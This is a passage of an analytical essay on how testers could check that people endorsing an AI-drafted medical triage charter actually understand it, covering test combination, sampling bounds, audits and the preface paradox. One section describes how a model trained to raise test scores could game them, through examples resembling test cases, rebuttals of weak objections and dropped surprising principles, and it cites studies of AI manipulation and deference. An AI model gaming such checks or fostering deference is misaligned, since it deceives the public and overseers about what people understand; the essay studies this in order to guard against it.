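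Even these people may accept the charter for something other than its reasons. The testers can check by asking again whether they accept it, and then proposing the ten-year cap described earlier. Someone who reconsiders because the cap would stop every year from counting equally is responding to the reasons, even if she couldn't have stated them an hour earlier.

How much forgetting matters depends on what the hospital network wants the panel to do. If the panel votes once, its members need to understand the charter when they vote, and forgetting it later does not weaken their votes as evidence. If the panel has to approve amendments every year, members who have forgotten why they accepted a rule may not notice when an amendment means that reason no longer applies.

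## Combining the tests into one verdict

Someone can pass any one of the six tests without understanding the charter, so the hospital's testers will want to combine several. The table compares all six. Where a test compares groups, a pass means the groups responded as they should, for example by accepting the charter more often when given good reasons but not when given false ones.

| Test | What a pass rules out | Who passes without understanding | Who fails despite understanding | Person or group |
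|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | Mistaking one's earlier opinion for the charter | Careful readers who defer | People who slip in the arithmetic or explain badly | Person |
| Change of wording | A large average effect of wording | People who skim, defer or never change their minds | People who read a real difference into the wording | Group |
| Change of presenter and reasons | Acceptance that follows the presenter, or any competent-sounding reason | People who dislike the false reason without seeing that it is false | People who already knew the good reason | Group |
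| Strong counterarguments | Yielding to every objection, or to none | Skilled debaters who can state any view | People who had already weighed the objection and look unmoved | Group for the response to objections; person for restating them |
| Paired rival presentations | Accepting whichever system an AI argues for | People with a fixed preference they can't explain | Fair-minded people who have heard only one side | Group for the choice; person for matching reasons to rules |
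| Delayed re-evaluation | A passing influence | People who remember saying yes and want to be consistent | People who have forgotten the reasons | Person, compared with an untreated group |

### The order of the tests

The tests of wording, presenter, reasons and rivals all measure how people react to reading the charter for the first time, so each needs people who have not taken part in the others. With the group sizes suggested earlier, the wording test needs 2,880 people, the presenter and reasons tests together need 2,400, and the rivals test needs 1,600, for a total of 6,880.

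The testers can recruit 2,400 fewer people by combining two of the tests. They recruit 480 people instead of 400 for each of the six presenter and reason groups, and give half of each group one wording and half the other. This provides 1,440 readers per wording without a separate experiment. But it measures the average effect of wording across all six groups, which could hide an effect that occurs only when the AI presents the charter.

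The panel of 400 then takes the tests that reveal something about individuals, in this order:

1. Panellists record their own verdicts on the 60 pairs of patients.
2. They read the charter and say whether they accept it.
3. They take the comprehension check and say again whether they accept the charter.
4. Those who accept it read a signed objection, a planted one or a neutral text, and restate the case against the charter.
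5. Panellists read the debate between the charter and its rival, then match reasons to rules.
6. They return after two or eight weeks.

The check comes before the objections because a good objection works through a consequence of the charter, and panellists would learn the rule being tested from it. This order also saves money, because if most panellists fail the check, the testers can stop, rewrite the explanation and start again with new people.

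Panellists read the objections before the debate because the AI defending the charter will answer its critics there, and those answers may make people resist later objections, as the inoculation experiments found. Panellists who read a planted objection are given the correction immediately and skip the debate, because someone who has just learned that the testers plant errors will look for errors everywhere.

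Repeating the question about acceptance can also affect the answers, because a person who has said yes three times may feel committed to that answer. To check for this, the testers can ask a random half of the panel only at step 2 and at the end of the day, then compare their final answers with those of the other half. The panellists will have spent hours on the charter that day, so their results eight weeks later will probably be better than those of citizens who read a leaflet.

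### What several passes are worth

Suppose 90 percent of people who understand the charter pass a test, and 40 percent of people who don't understand it also pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a panellist understands the charter by 0.90/0.40 = 2.25. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability rises from 50 percent to 2.25/3.25, or 69 percent.

If she passes five such tests, the odds become 2.25⁵, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98 percent. But this calculation assumes *conditional independence*, which means that among people who don't understand the charter, those who pass one test are no more likely than the rest to pass another, and that the same is true among people who do understand it. If everyone who passes one test also passes the other four, the last four results add no information, and the probability stays at 69 percent.

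Real tests will fall somewhere in between. Suppose a third of the people who don't understand the charter are articulate people who defer to the AI and pass each test 90 percent of the time, the same rate as people who understand. The other two-thirds pass 15 percent of the time. The average pass rate among people who don't understand is still 40 percent, so a tester who looked at one test at a time would notice nothing unusual. The table gives the probability that a panellist understands after she has passed every test so far.

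| Tests passed | Independent results | One in three is articulate and defers | Results always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 74% | 69% |
| 3 | 92% | 75% | 69% |
| 5 | 98% | 75% | 69% |

In the middle column, two passes screen out nearly everyone except the articulate deferrers. More tests of the same kind can't screen them out, so the probability would never go above 75 percent.

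People who read closely, remember what they read and write well have an advantage on the comprehension check, the restatement of objections, the matching of reasons to rules and the follow-up. They can do well on all four and still accept the charter because the AI recommended it. Stubborn people have a similar advantage on questions about whether they still accept the charter, since they keep saying yes after an objection, a debate and a delay. The tests may also share a faulty answer key. If the key gets a priority rule wrong, careful readers lose marks every time that rule comes up.

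People who understand can also fail several tests for the same reason. The retired nurse who explains herself badly may lose marks on the restatement, the case against the charter and the reasons she gives at the follow-up. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the equivalent problem in medicine: when two tests are positively dependent, the second is worse at detecting the cases the first missed. Requiring a pass on all five tests would be harsh even if they were independent, because only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the people who understand would pass.

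Dependence between tests is common in medicine, and analysts often ignore it. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* modeled five tests for a bacterial infection as conditionally independent. The model predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* reviewed 22 British health technology assessments, of which 16 considered combinations of tests. Most of the 16 either did not discuss dependence or assumed there was none.

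The melioidosis researchers could look for dependence without a perfect test for the disease by using a *latent class model*, which sorts people into hidden groups according to their pattern of results. The same method would fail badly for the hospital in the example above. Articulate deferrers have the same pass rates as people who understand, so the model would put them in one group and still fit the data perfectly. The testers might then report that two-thirds of the panel understand the charter when only half do.

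They therefore need some people whose level of understanding they already know. They could have a good teacher take 100 volunteers through the charter until the volunteers can teach it themselves. Another 100 would get a sheet of polished arguments and model answers, and a bonus for every test they pass. A few of these would work out the reasons for themselves, so the comparison is only approximate. If 60 of the taught volunteers and 20 of the coached ones pass all five tests, then passing all five has a likelihood ratio of 3. *The Headphone and Loudspeaker Test–Part II* deals with dependence in much the same way. Its three listening tests, which check whether people in online experiments are wearing headphones, turned out not to be conditionally independent, so the researchers treated each combination as a single test and measured its accuracy directly.

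A different kind of test helps more than another test of the same kind. For example, the AI could recommend the ten-year cap described earlier without mentioning that it conflicts with the equal worth of every year. A panellist who accepted the charter because every year has equal worth should object or at least hesitate, while one who defers to the AI will probably agree. Suppose 80 percent of those who understand pass this test, and 20 percent of everyone else, including the articulate. The probability that a panellist understands is then 92 percent after two ordinary passes and a pass on this test, compared with 75 percent after five ordinary passes.

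All these figures start from even odds. Group results can suggest a better starting point, although they cannot show whether a particular panellist understands. In the earlier example of Panel A, the AI's bare recommendation raised acceptance of the charter from 53 to 76 percent. At least 23 of every 76 people who accepted the charter after that recommendation would therefore have refused it otherwise. At most 70 percent of them can have based their endorsement on understanding, and the true share could be much lower. If it is a quarter, one ordinary pass raises the probability to only 43 percent.

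### Comparing an AI's influence with deliberation

Testers can also examine how the AI influenced people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and lets people reflect, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. Testers can't easily tell which of the two occurred just from seeing that someone's opinion changed.

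In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing the change with what happens in a *deliberative poll*, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers ask a representative random sample of citizens for their opinions on some policies. The citizens then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and give their opinions again. People who disagree about a policy may still accept this as a fair way to change someone's mind.

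The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the design of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people in the US to each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This association was significant for the proposals about chatbots (*p* = 0.01) and for the others (*p* = 0.02). There was no significant association among people who had talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so an association would have been harder to detect. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and compelling than others.

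Unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not reduce polarisation. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but was practically unchanged after the AI conversations (+0.03). Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though the difference from the travel group was not significant (*p* = 0.07). In the polls, they had moved closer together. Hewitt and his co-authors suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but their data can't confirm this.

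Another experiment suggests that an AI can improve how people see their political opponents without bringing the two sides' opinions closer. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk to a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. When the chatbot defied expectations, for instance by posing as an opponent who agreed with them, people felt less hostile and saw a smaller gap between the parties. Their own positions did not change, and most of the effects had disappeared when the researchers followed up at least four weeks later.

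Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the influence of the models they tested is broadly desirable. But their benchmark can't detect deference to a well-informed adviser, which is an important gap for the hospital's purposes. If a chatbot passes on the same arguments as the experts in a deliberative poll, people who take its word will move in the same direction as people who spent a weekend weighing those arguments.

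The comparison could still help the hospital find influence beyond what deliberation produces. Suppose acceptance of the charter rises from 59 to 63 percent in a small deliberative poll the network holds without the AI, and from 59 to 78 percent after the AI's explanation. The testers then need to explain the extra 15 points. Some or all of that difference may be due to deference, but the AI may also have explained the charter better than the experts did. Hewitt and colleagues recognise this possibility and recommend investigating large differences one by one instead of treating each as a fault.

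### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's value judgements, actions or beliefs about reality. It was meant to rate the potential to distort value judgements as severe if, for example, the user systematically handed moral questions to Claude and called its judgement better than their own.

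Anthropic, which makes Claude and published the research, reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. These rates depend on the AI's ratings. In a validation sample, more than 95 percent of those ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient because the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

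The study also provides criteria for telling genuine moral learning from distortion that has actually happened. In genuine learning, the user reflects on the AI's view, pushes back and integrates what they accept, until the new view feels like their own and fits their deeper commitments. They say something like "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me". Their position may change completely, for instance because the AI corrected a factual mistake behind it. A conversation counts as distortion only if it shows that the user adopted a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence.

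By this standard, the researchers found no distorted value judgements in the main sample. They warn that they may have missed some, since people may never notice the distortion or may not return to the same conversation to complain. The criteria are also unsuitable for finding deference because they require regret, and a panellist who accepts the charter on the AI's word and remains happy with it will never meet them. The paper treats deference as potentially harmless because it examines whether people act on their own values, not whether they understand a proposal.

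If panellists agree to share their conversations with an AI, the hospital could check them for the signs of genuine learning. A panellist who argued with the AI and changed only part of her view has given some evidence of thinking for herself. But an articulate person who defers to the AI can also say "I've decided". Looking for manipulative tactics in transcripts has a similar problem. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 conversations between people and AI, found that frameworks for identifying such tactics did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

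### When the AI learns to pass the tests

An AI company could train a model to write charters and explanations that raise people's scores on these tests, so that people who endorse a charter pass whether or not they understand it. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

Some of this training would be welcome, because teaching people the rule is one way to get them through held-out cases. But the model could also learn shortcuts. Its explanation could work through examples that closely resemble the test cases, or supply a ready-made statement of the opponents' view. It could refute weak objections so that readers resist strong ones. The model could also drop any principle that surprises people, which would leave the testers with few cases that distinguish people who understand the values from people who don't.

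Training on people's approval instead would not avoid the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. The researchers also tested a preference model, which AI developers use to score answers during training. The preference model chose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite answers that would take over the user's judgement. The chosen answers were about as likely to do this as unselected ones. Hewitt and colleagues likewise say that their benchmark should not be a training target.

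The hospital's main protection is a secret bank of cases, objections and planted errors kept by independent testers. The AI's developer never sees the bank before a decision. Afterwards, the testers publish the cases they used so that the public can check them, and they write new ones.

Even with secrecy, a developer that can keep trying can get an inflated score by luck. Suppose it submits 20 explanations, each with a true pass rate of about 55 percent, and tests each on a new panel of 400 people. Each measured pass rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the highest of the 20 will on average be nearly 5 points too high. The testers should limit the number of attempts and repeat the test with new people before they trust the highest score.

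The developer can also train for the format of a test without knowing the cases. To detect this, the testers can hold back a new format. For example, they might show panellists five verdicts by an imaginary clerk and ask which one breaks the charter's rules. Suppose that with an older explanation, 70 percent of people pass the familiar tests and 64 percent pass the new one, while with a specially trained explanation, 90 percent and 66 percent do. The training added 20 points on the familiar tests but only 2 on the new one, so most of the gain probably doesn't come from better understanding.

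### Understanding and the right to a say

A more serious objection is that nobody should have to pass a test to have a say in the rules they live under. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters to be able to read any section of it, or to understand a section or give a "reasonable interpretation" of it after hearing it read. Local officials judged the answers and used the requirement to keep Black citizens from voting. Congress suspended literacy tests in much of the South in 1965 and nationwide in 1970.

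A comprehension check on a charter would be uncomfortably similar. People who left school early, have poor eyesight or speak another language at home would fail more often, and some of them are the patients the charter would affect most. Fair marking would remove the officials' bias but not the objection. The 78-year-old who may lose her place to a younger patient has a claim to be heard because the rule will bind her, whether or not she can calculate expected years.

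This is a decisive argument against using the tests to decide who may vote. The tests could still be used to judge how much the panel's verdict reveals about the charter, but this can exclude people indirectly. In the earlier example, 78 percent of the whole panel accepted the charter, compared with 65 percent of those who passed the check. If the network requires two-thirds support and uses the lower figure, the charter is rejected, and the 180 people who failed the check have in effect lost their votes.

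The network should therefore publish both figures and treat the gap as a fault in the explanation. It should then explain the charter again, aloud and with examples where that helps, and have everyone vote again. Suppose 100 of the 180 now pass and accept the charter at the same rate as those who passed before, while nobody else changes their mind. Acceptance is then 143 + 65 + 75 = 283 out of 400, or 71 percent. The charter still has enough support, and the total includes the votes of people who can't pass the check.

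The network also has to decide in advance how many times it will repeat the vote, or it could keep explaining until it gets the answer it wants. The check should also apply to people who vote against the charter. Someone who voted no because she thought nobody over 75 would be treated has misunderstood it as much as someone who voted yes because he thought the patients most likely to recover would always come first. If the gap remains after the last vote, the network can still adopt the charter, but for one year instead of ten, with a review of the cases people most often got wrong.

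## Sampling the implications of a very large value system

A charter of 40 principles is *surveyable*, meaning small and clear enough for one person to check as a whole. Suppose a national health service asks the AI to extend the charter to every treatment and waiting list, and the AI returns 4,000 principles. No panellist can examine everything these imply, so the testers have to draw a sample of implications and work out what they can infer from it about the rest.

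### What makes a system too large

Interactions between principles, such as one creating an exception to another, are a bigger obstacle than length. At two minutes each, someone could read all 4,000 principles in 133 hours. But 4,000 principles form 4,000 × 3,999 / 2 = 7,998,000 pairs, compared with 780 for the hospital's 40 principles. At a minute per pair, checking them would take one person about 67 years of full-time work. There are also nearly 11 billion groups of three.

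The derivations get longer too. The hospital's rule about expected years takes one multiplication per patient. In the national system, one principle might decide whether a patient counts as urgent, another which waiting list that puts them on, and a third who on the list can be moved up. If a verdict takes 50 such steps, someone who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will get all of them right only about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). So even a system of ten principles could be unsurveyable if deriving its verdicts took enough steps.

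### What 300 accepted implications establish

Take an implication to be one case together with the system's verdict on it. Suppose an endorser who understood every implication would reject a proportion *p* of them. The testers draw 300 at random, and she derives each verdict correctly, as in the comprehension check, and accepts it. The bound on *p* follows in four steps:

1. The chance that she accepts one randomly drawn implication is 1 − *p*.
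2. The chance that she accepts all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.
3. The testers look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, so (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/300, or 1 percent.

If the endorser would reject more than about 1 percent of all implications, a sample of 300 would contain no rejections less than 5 percent of the time. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true figure is below about 1 percent. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the limit is 3/*n* when a sample of *n* contains no rejections. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. If the endorser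 rejects one of the 300 implications, the limit rises to 1.6 percent, and if she rejects two, it rises to 2.1 percent.

A one percent limit still allows about 10,000 decisions in a million that she would reject. To lower the limit to ten in a million, she would have to work through 300,000 cases.

The 10,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends starting from what is already known about the risk. Suppose the health service knows that patients would reject about 5,000 of every million decisions its doctors currently make. It might turn the new system down because 10,000 is more than 5,000, even though its best estimate for the new system could be below 5,000. If the testers treat every value of *p* as equally likely beforehand, the average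 estimate after 300 acceptances is about 3,300 in a million. Another common way of representing ignorance gives half that, so the testers need to state their starting assumptions.

A sample with no rejections should also make them suspicious, because people make mistakes. A panellist who agreed with all 300 verdicts but had a 2 percent chance of mistakenly rejecting each one would have only a 0.2 percent chance of accepting them all, whereas someone who accepts whatever she is shown would always do so.

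The testers can check for this by mixing in verdicts they have reversed. If the panellist rejects only a proportion *s* of the reversed verdicts, she may catch only a similar proportion of real faults, in which case the limit becomes 3/(300*s*). If *s* is 60 percent, the limit rises from 1 percent to 1.7 percent. It should be higher still if reversed verdicts are easier to spot than real faults.

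### What a clean sample misses

Suppose one of the 4,000 principles is to give each ventilator to the patient with the most expected years to gain, and another is to review every allocation daily. Each seems sensible, but together they can require a hospital to take a ventilator from a conscious patient who will die without it, because a younger patient arrived overnight. If this happens in 1 decision in 10,000, the chance that a sample of 300 decisions contains no such case is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97 percent. The table shows the chance of missing other kinds of cases.

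| Frequency of the class | Cases per million decisions | Missed by 300 draws | Missed by 3,000 draws | Missed by 30,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 74% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 97% | 74% | 5% |

The bound gives every rejected verdict equal weight, so 100 patients who lose a ventilator count for less than 5,000 who wait an extra week for a knee operation.

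The result also holds only for cases like those the testers sampled. If they sampled last year's admissions, it may not apply in a pandemic, when ventilators run short everywhere and the same conflict might arise in 1 decision in 50. The system can also change the cases, because doctors who know that a certain diagnosis moves patients up the list may record it more often.

Some faults are visible only across many verdicts. A panellist might accept each of 300 decisions in which a disabled patient waits a little longer than someone else, because each has a plausible reason. The same panellist might still object on learning that disabled patients wait longer in nearly every decision of this kind. The testers should show panellists totals for groups of patients as well as individual cases.

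A panellist could also accept 300 verdicts without understanding the reasons that unite them. She could approve the first because the patient is young, the second because the treatment is cheap and the third because the patient has waited longest. She would then have 300 opinions that happen to match the system's verdicts. If the drafters replaced the reasons behind those verdicts, she would have no cause to reconsider her opinions.

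### Drawing more of the cases that matter most

Financial auditors have a similar difficulty, because a few large transactions can matter more than thousands of small ones. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) describes a way to estimate what fraction of the total money is misstated, to a chosen accuracy and level of confidence. Auditors can give some transactions a higher chance of being drawn, and the calculation corrects for this. They can use an AI's predictions about which entries are wrong to guide the draws. If the predictions are unrelated to the real errors, the method gives them little weight.

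For the health service, the testers could flag the 1 percent of decisions with the highest stakes and draw 300 cases from those alone. If all the ventilator cases are flagged, they make up 1 in 100 flagged decisions, and the chance that the sample includes none of them falls from 97 to 5 percent. But if only half are flagged, that chance is 22 percent, and a sample of the unflagged decisions is very unlikely to include any either. The testers also need a second sample for ordinary decisions, which doubles the work.

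A transaction has a monetary amount, but someone has to judge how serious a medical decision is. If the AI that wrote the principles does this, it may rate the ventilator case as routine for the same reason it failed to exclude that case. Patients and nurses who had no part in the drafting should judge the seriousness instead.

### Searching for objectionable cases

The testers can search for bad cases rather than wait for one to turn up. Banks do this in *reverse stress testing*, where they start from a disastrous outcome and work back to the events that could cause it. The health service's testers would start with an outcome that nobody on the panel would accept, such as a conscious patient losing her ventilator, and ask which combinations of facts and principles would produce it.

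An AI could return thousands of these combinations, more than any panel could discuss. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) reduces such a set to a short list of plausible scenarios with different storylines. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, warns that choosing scenarios by hand can miss dangerous combinations or overemphasise implausible ones. His method instead extrapolates from ordinary data to extreme but plausible cases. It worked in two models of financial networks, even where other methods produced no extreme cases. But it needs a numerical measure of loss, which moral objections don't provide.

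*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest existing search of a value system. The researchers took a list of 3,307 values that the chatbot Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered the requests, and the researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among the models.

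The researchers then used disagreement among models to look for faults in the document OpenAI publishes to govern its models' behaviour. Three AI judges checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the document. A majority of judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7 percent of the cases where the models disagreed least and 9.7 percent of the cases where they disagreed most. Some of the high-disagreement cases exposed contradictions between the document's principles. Disagreement among models can therefore help people find the parts of a long text that most need their attention. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same approach, but with models from different companies, because models from one family share biases and may agree about an unclear text.

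This method has two weaknesses as a test of endorsement. If all the models take the ventilator away from the conscious patient, nobody looks at the case, because the models don't disagree. The judges were also unreliable. Any two agreed only about 70 percent of the time, and the 9.7 percent rises to 49.4 percent if one judge's objection is enough.

The testers also can't learn from a search how common bad cases are. If the searchers find 40 objectionable cases, those might be all there are or a tiny fraction. If they find none, they may have been poor at searching. To measure how well they search, the testers can secretly add 20 principles that lead to objectionable verdicts. Searchers who find 18 of them have probably also found most of the real faults that are about as hard to find.

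### Covering combinations of principles

The ventilator case arises from two principles that are harmless separately, and software engineers have long dealt with faults of this kind. In *combinatorial interaction testing*, they choose test runs so that every combination of two settings, or of three or more, occurs at least once. Each run covers many pairs at once, so the method can require few runs. Forty on/off settings have about a trillion possible combinations, but nine runs are enough to include all four combinations of every pair. For 4,000 settings, it takes 16 runs.

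A case built this way would involve about half of the 4,000 principles, so nobody could derive its verdict. If a readable case can involve at most six principles, it covers 15 pairs. Covering every pair then takes at least 780/15 = 52 cases for the hospital's charter and at least 533,200 for the national system. At five minutes each, the national system's cases would take one person 22 years of full-time work. The testers can leave out pairs that never apply to the same patient, which may be most of them, but they have to be sure which pairs those are. Even Zhang and colleagues, who had AI models write and answer the cases, sampled at most 2.7 percent of the possible pairs.

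Testing pairs would be a good compromise if most faults came from pairs. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), earlier studies of software faults found that testing every pair could detect over 70 percent of them, every group of three about 90 percent, and every group of six nearly all. But *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports results for train-control software that suggest even groups of four may be too small, although it calls them inconclusive. It adds that the behaviour of such programs also depends on choosing the right values on continuous scales. The same is true of the charter, where a small drop in a patient's chance of recovery can reverse a verdict.

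All these figures are about programs that failed to do what their makers intended. Nobody seems to have measured how many principles typically combine to produce a verdict that people find wrong, so the 70 percent may not carry over to value systems.

A computer can check every pair for outright contradictions. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes software that uses language models to turn policies into formal rules, then uses a logic solver to find overlapping rules that both require and forbid the same thing. This check depends on an accurate translation, and it would miss the ventilator case because the two principles don't contradict each other.

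The testers can still sample every part of the system, for example by drawing 300 cases from each of ten groups of related pairs. If the panellist accepts all 3,000, the limit for each group is 1 percent. If the ten groups are equally common in practice, the limit for the whole system is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent, so reporting 1 percent for the whole system would be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that combining separate limits compounds pessimism in this way.

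### What election audits can guarantee

Some American election officials check results with a *risk-limiting audit*. They draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. With a 5 percent limit, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of correcting a wrong outcome.

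The health service's testers can use the same kind of running test to check that an endorser would reject fewer than 1 percent of implications. They start with a score of 1. Each accepted implication multiplies the score by 0.999/0.990, the ratio of the chances of acceptance at rejection rates of 0.1 and 1 percent. Each rejected implication divides it by 10. The testers stop when the score reaches 20, which takes about 330 implications if all are accepted, or about 590 if one is rejected. If the true rejection rate is 1 percent or more, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent, however often they check the score.

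This is better than requiring 300 acceptances in a row. A system with a rejection rate of only 0.1 percent would fail that test about a quarter of the time, and the testers would then be tempted to draw a fresh sample. If they allow five attempts, a system with a 1 percent rejection rate has a 22 percent chance of passing at least once.

Close results need larger samples to confirm. *Checking election outcome accuracy* (2009) shows how the number of ballots to audit rises as the winning margin shrinks. In the health service's test, confirmation takes about 450 cases on average when the true rate is 0.1 percent, but about 1,900 when it is 0.5 percent, even with a score designed for that higher rate.

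But the guarantee depends on two things that a value system lacks. The first is a complete and trustworthy record. *RiLACS* (2021) points out that trustworthy elections start with such a record, and the paper ballots exist before anyone audits them. The testers have no complete list of implications, so they can draw at random only from cases that somebody has written or a program has generated. The second is a full count. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that a full hand count gives the right outcome by definition, so an audit can correct an error as well as detect one. If the score for the national system never reaches 20, nobody can check all 8 million pairs to settle the matter. The health service can then reject the system, cut it down to a size that people can check, or adopt only the parts that passed.

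### Believing each principle but not all of them

Suppose each principle passes every test, and the panel is 99.9 percent confident in each one. If the principles are independent, the panel's confidence that all 40 in the hospital's charter are right should be 0.999⁴⁰, or 96 percent. For the 4,000 in the national system, it should be 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 1.8 percent, and the panel should expect about four to be wrong. To be 95 percent confident that all 4,000 are right, the panel would need to be 99.9987 percent confident in each.

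Confidence in the whole system depends heavily on whether its principles are independent. If they all rest on one idea, so that they are either all right or all wrong, that confidence could be as high as 99.9 percent. But a panel that relied on this would need very strong grounds for accepting that idea.

In *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), the philosopher David Makinson describes the general problem through the example of a writer who believes every statement in his new book. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that this one contains some. Each belief is reasonable, but they can't all be true. Makinson's tentative answer is that each belief can be rational even though the set is not. He admits the unwelcome consequence that the writer would have to change his beliefs to make the set rational but doesn't know which to change. Makinson's later paper *Logical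 questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* treats joining claims together as a "lossy" rule of inference.

A panellist is in the writer's position if she accepts each of the 4,000 principles and expects that some are wrong. Endorsing the whole might then mean accepting it as the best available approximation, since it can't sensibly mean believing that every principle is right. Cevolani (2017), in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, argues that the writer accepts the book in this way. Newton's physics is false, but it is closer to the whole truth than the true statement that the planets orbit the sun, because it is so much more informative. Cevolani proves that if a book's claims are logically independent, the version with the highest expected closeness to the truth includes exactly the claims whose probability is above a threshold.

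Endorsing a system then means comparing it with its rivals, which suits a health service that has to adopt some set of rules. But principles with priorities and exceptions are not independent, and Cevolani concedes that no equally simple result holds in general. A system can also be close to the truth overall and still do terrible harm. A cruder system that gets more small things wrong but never takes a ventilator from a conscious patient may be the better choice.

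Adopting a value system also commits people to acting on it, so the version of the paradox about intentions may fit better than the one about beliefs. Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, imagines Sam, who makes 100 carefully researched New Year's resolutions. An all-knowing demon tells her that at least one would be terrible and offers to thwart it, without revealing which. Sam reasonably accepts, but still intends to carry out each resolution. Goldstein argues that intentions come in degrees, so Sam can be strongly committed to each resolution and barely committed to the complete set.

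Nobody at the health service knows which principles are the terrible ones, so a substitute for the demon has to recognise bad verdicts as they come up. Doctors could have the power to suspend any verdict that would cause irreversible harm until a committee has reviewed it. The panel would then endorse the system together with this safeguard. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher defends a similar attitude in researchers, who can be committed advocates of a theory during an inquiry without believing it. But a researcher can be wrong for years without serious harm, whereas a patient who loses her ventilator can't wait for the next review.

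Even this endorsement is only partly based on understanding. If the drafters reversed one of the 4,000 principles without telling her, a panellist who has studied 300 implications would probably not notice, so her acceptance of the system does not depend on what that principle implies. It can depend on the main reasons behind the system, the verdicts she has worked through and the power to suspend the other verdicts. The testers can check each of these by changing it and asking her again whether she accepts the system.

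## Dividing the work when no one can survey the whole

One panellist can study a few hundred implications of the national system. But a health service can recruit thousands of panellists, shorten the text, or have AIs search for the parts that most need checking. It can also ask people to approve the procedure that produced the system instead of the system itself. Each option keeps some link between acceptance and understanding, although none lets anyone understand all 4,000 principles.

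### Splitting the principles among panels

The service could give 40 principles to each of 100 panels, so that every panel had a text as short as the hospital's charter and could take all the tests. But together the panels would examine only 100 × 780 = 78,000 of the 7,998,000 pairs, just under 1 percent. If the service assigned the principles at random, the one about expected years and the one about daily reviews would almost certainly go to different panels, and nobody would notice that the two principles together can take a ventilator from a conscious patient. The service would need more than 10,000 panels to have every pair examined at least once.

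A second difficulty would remain even if everyone studied every relevant principle. Suppose it takes three principles to remove the ventilator, because the system also has to say that a review may withdraw treatment that has already begun. Three panellists vote as follows:

| | Most expected years first | Review every allocation daily | A review may withdraw treatment | Take the ventilator away |
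|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

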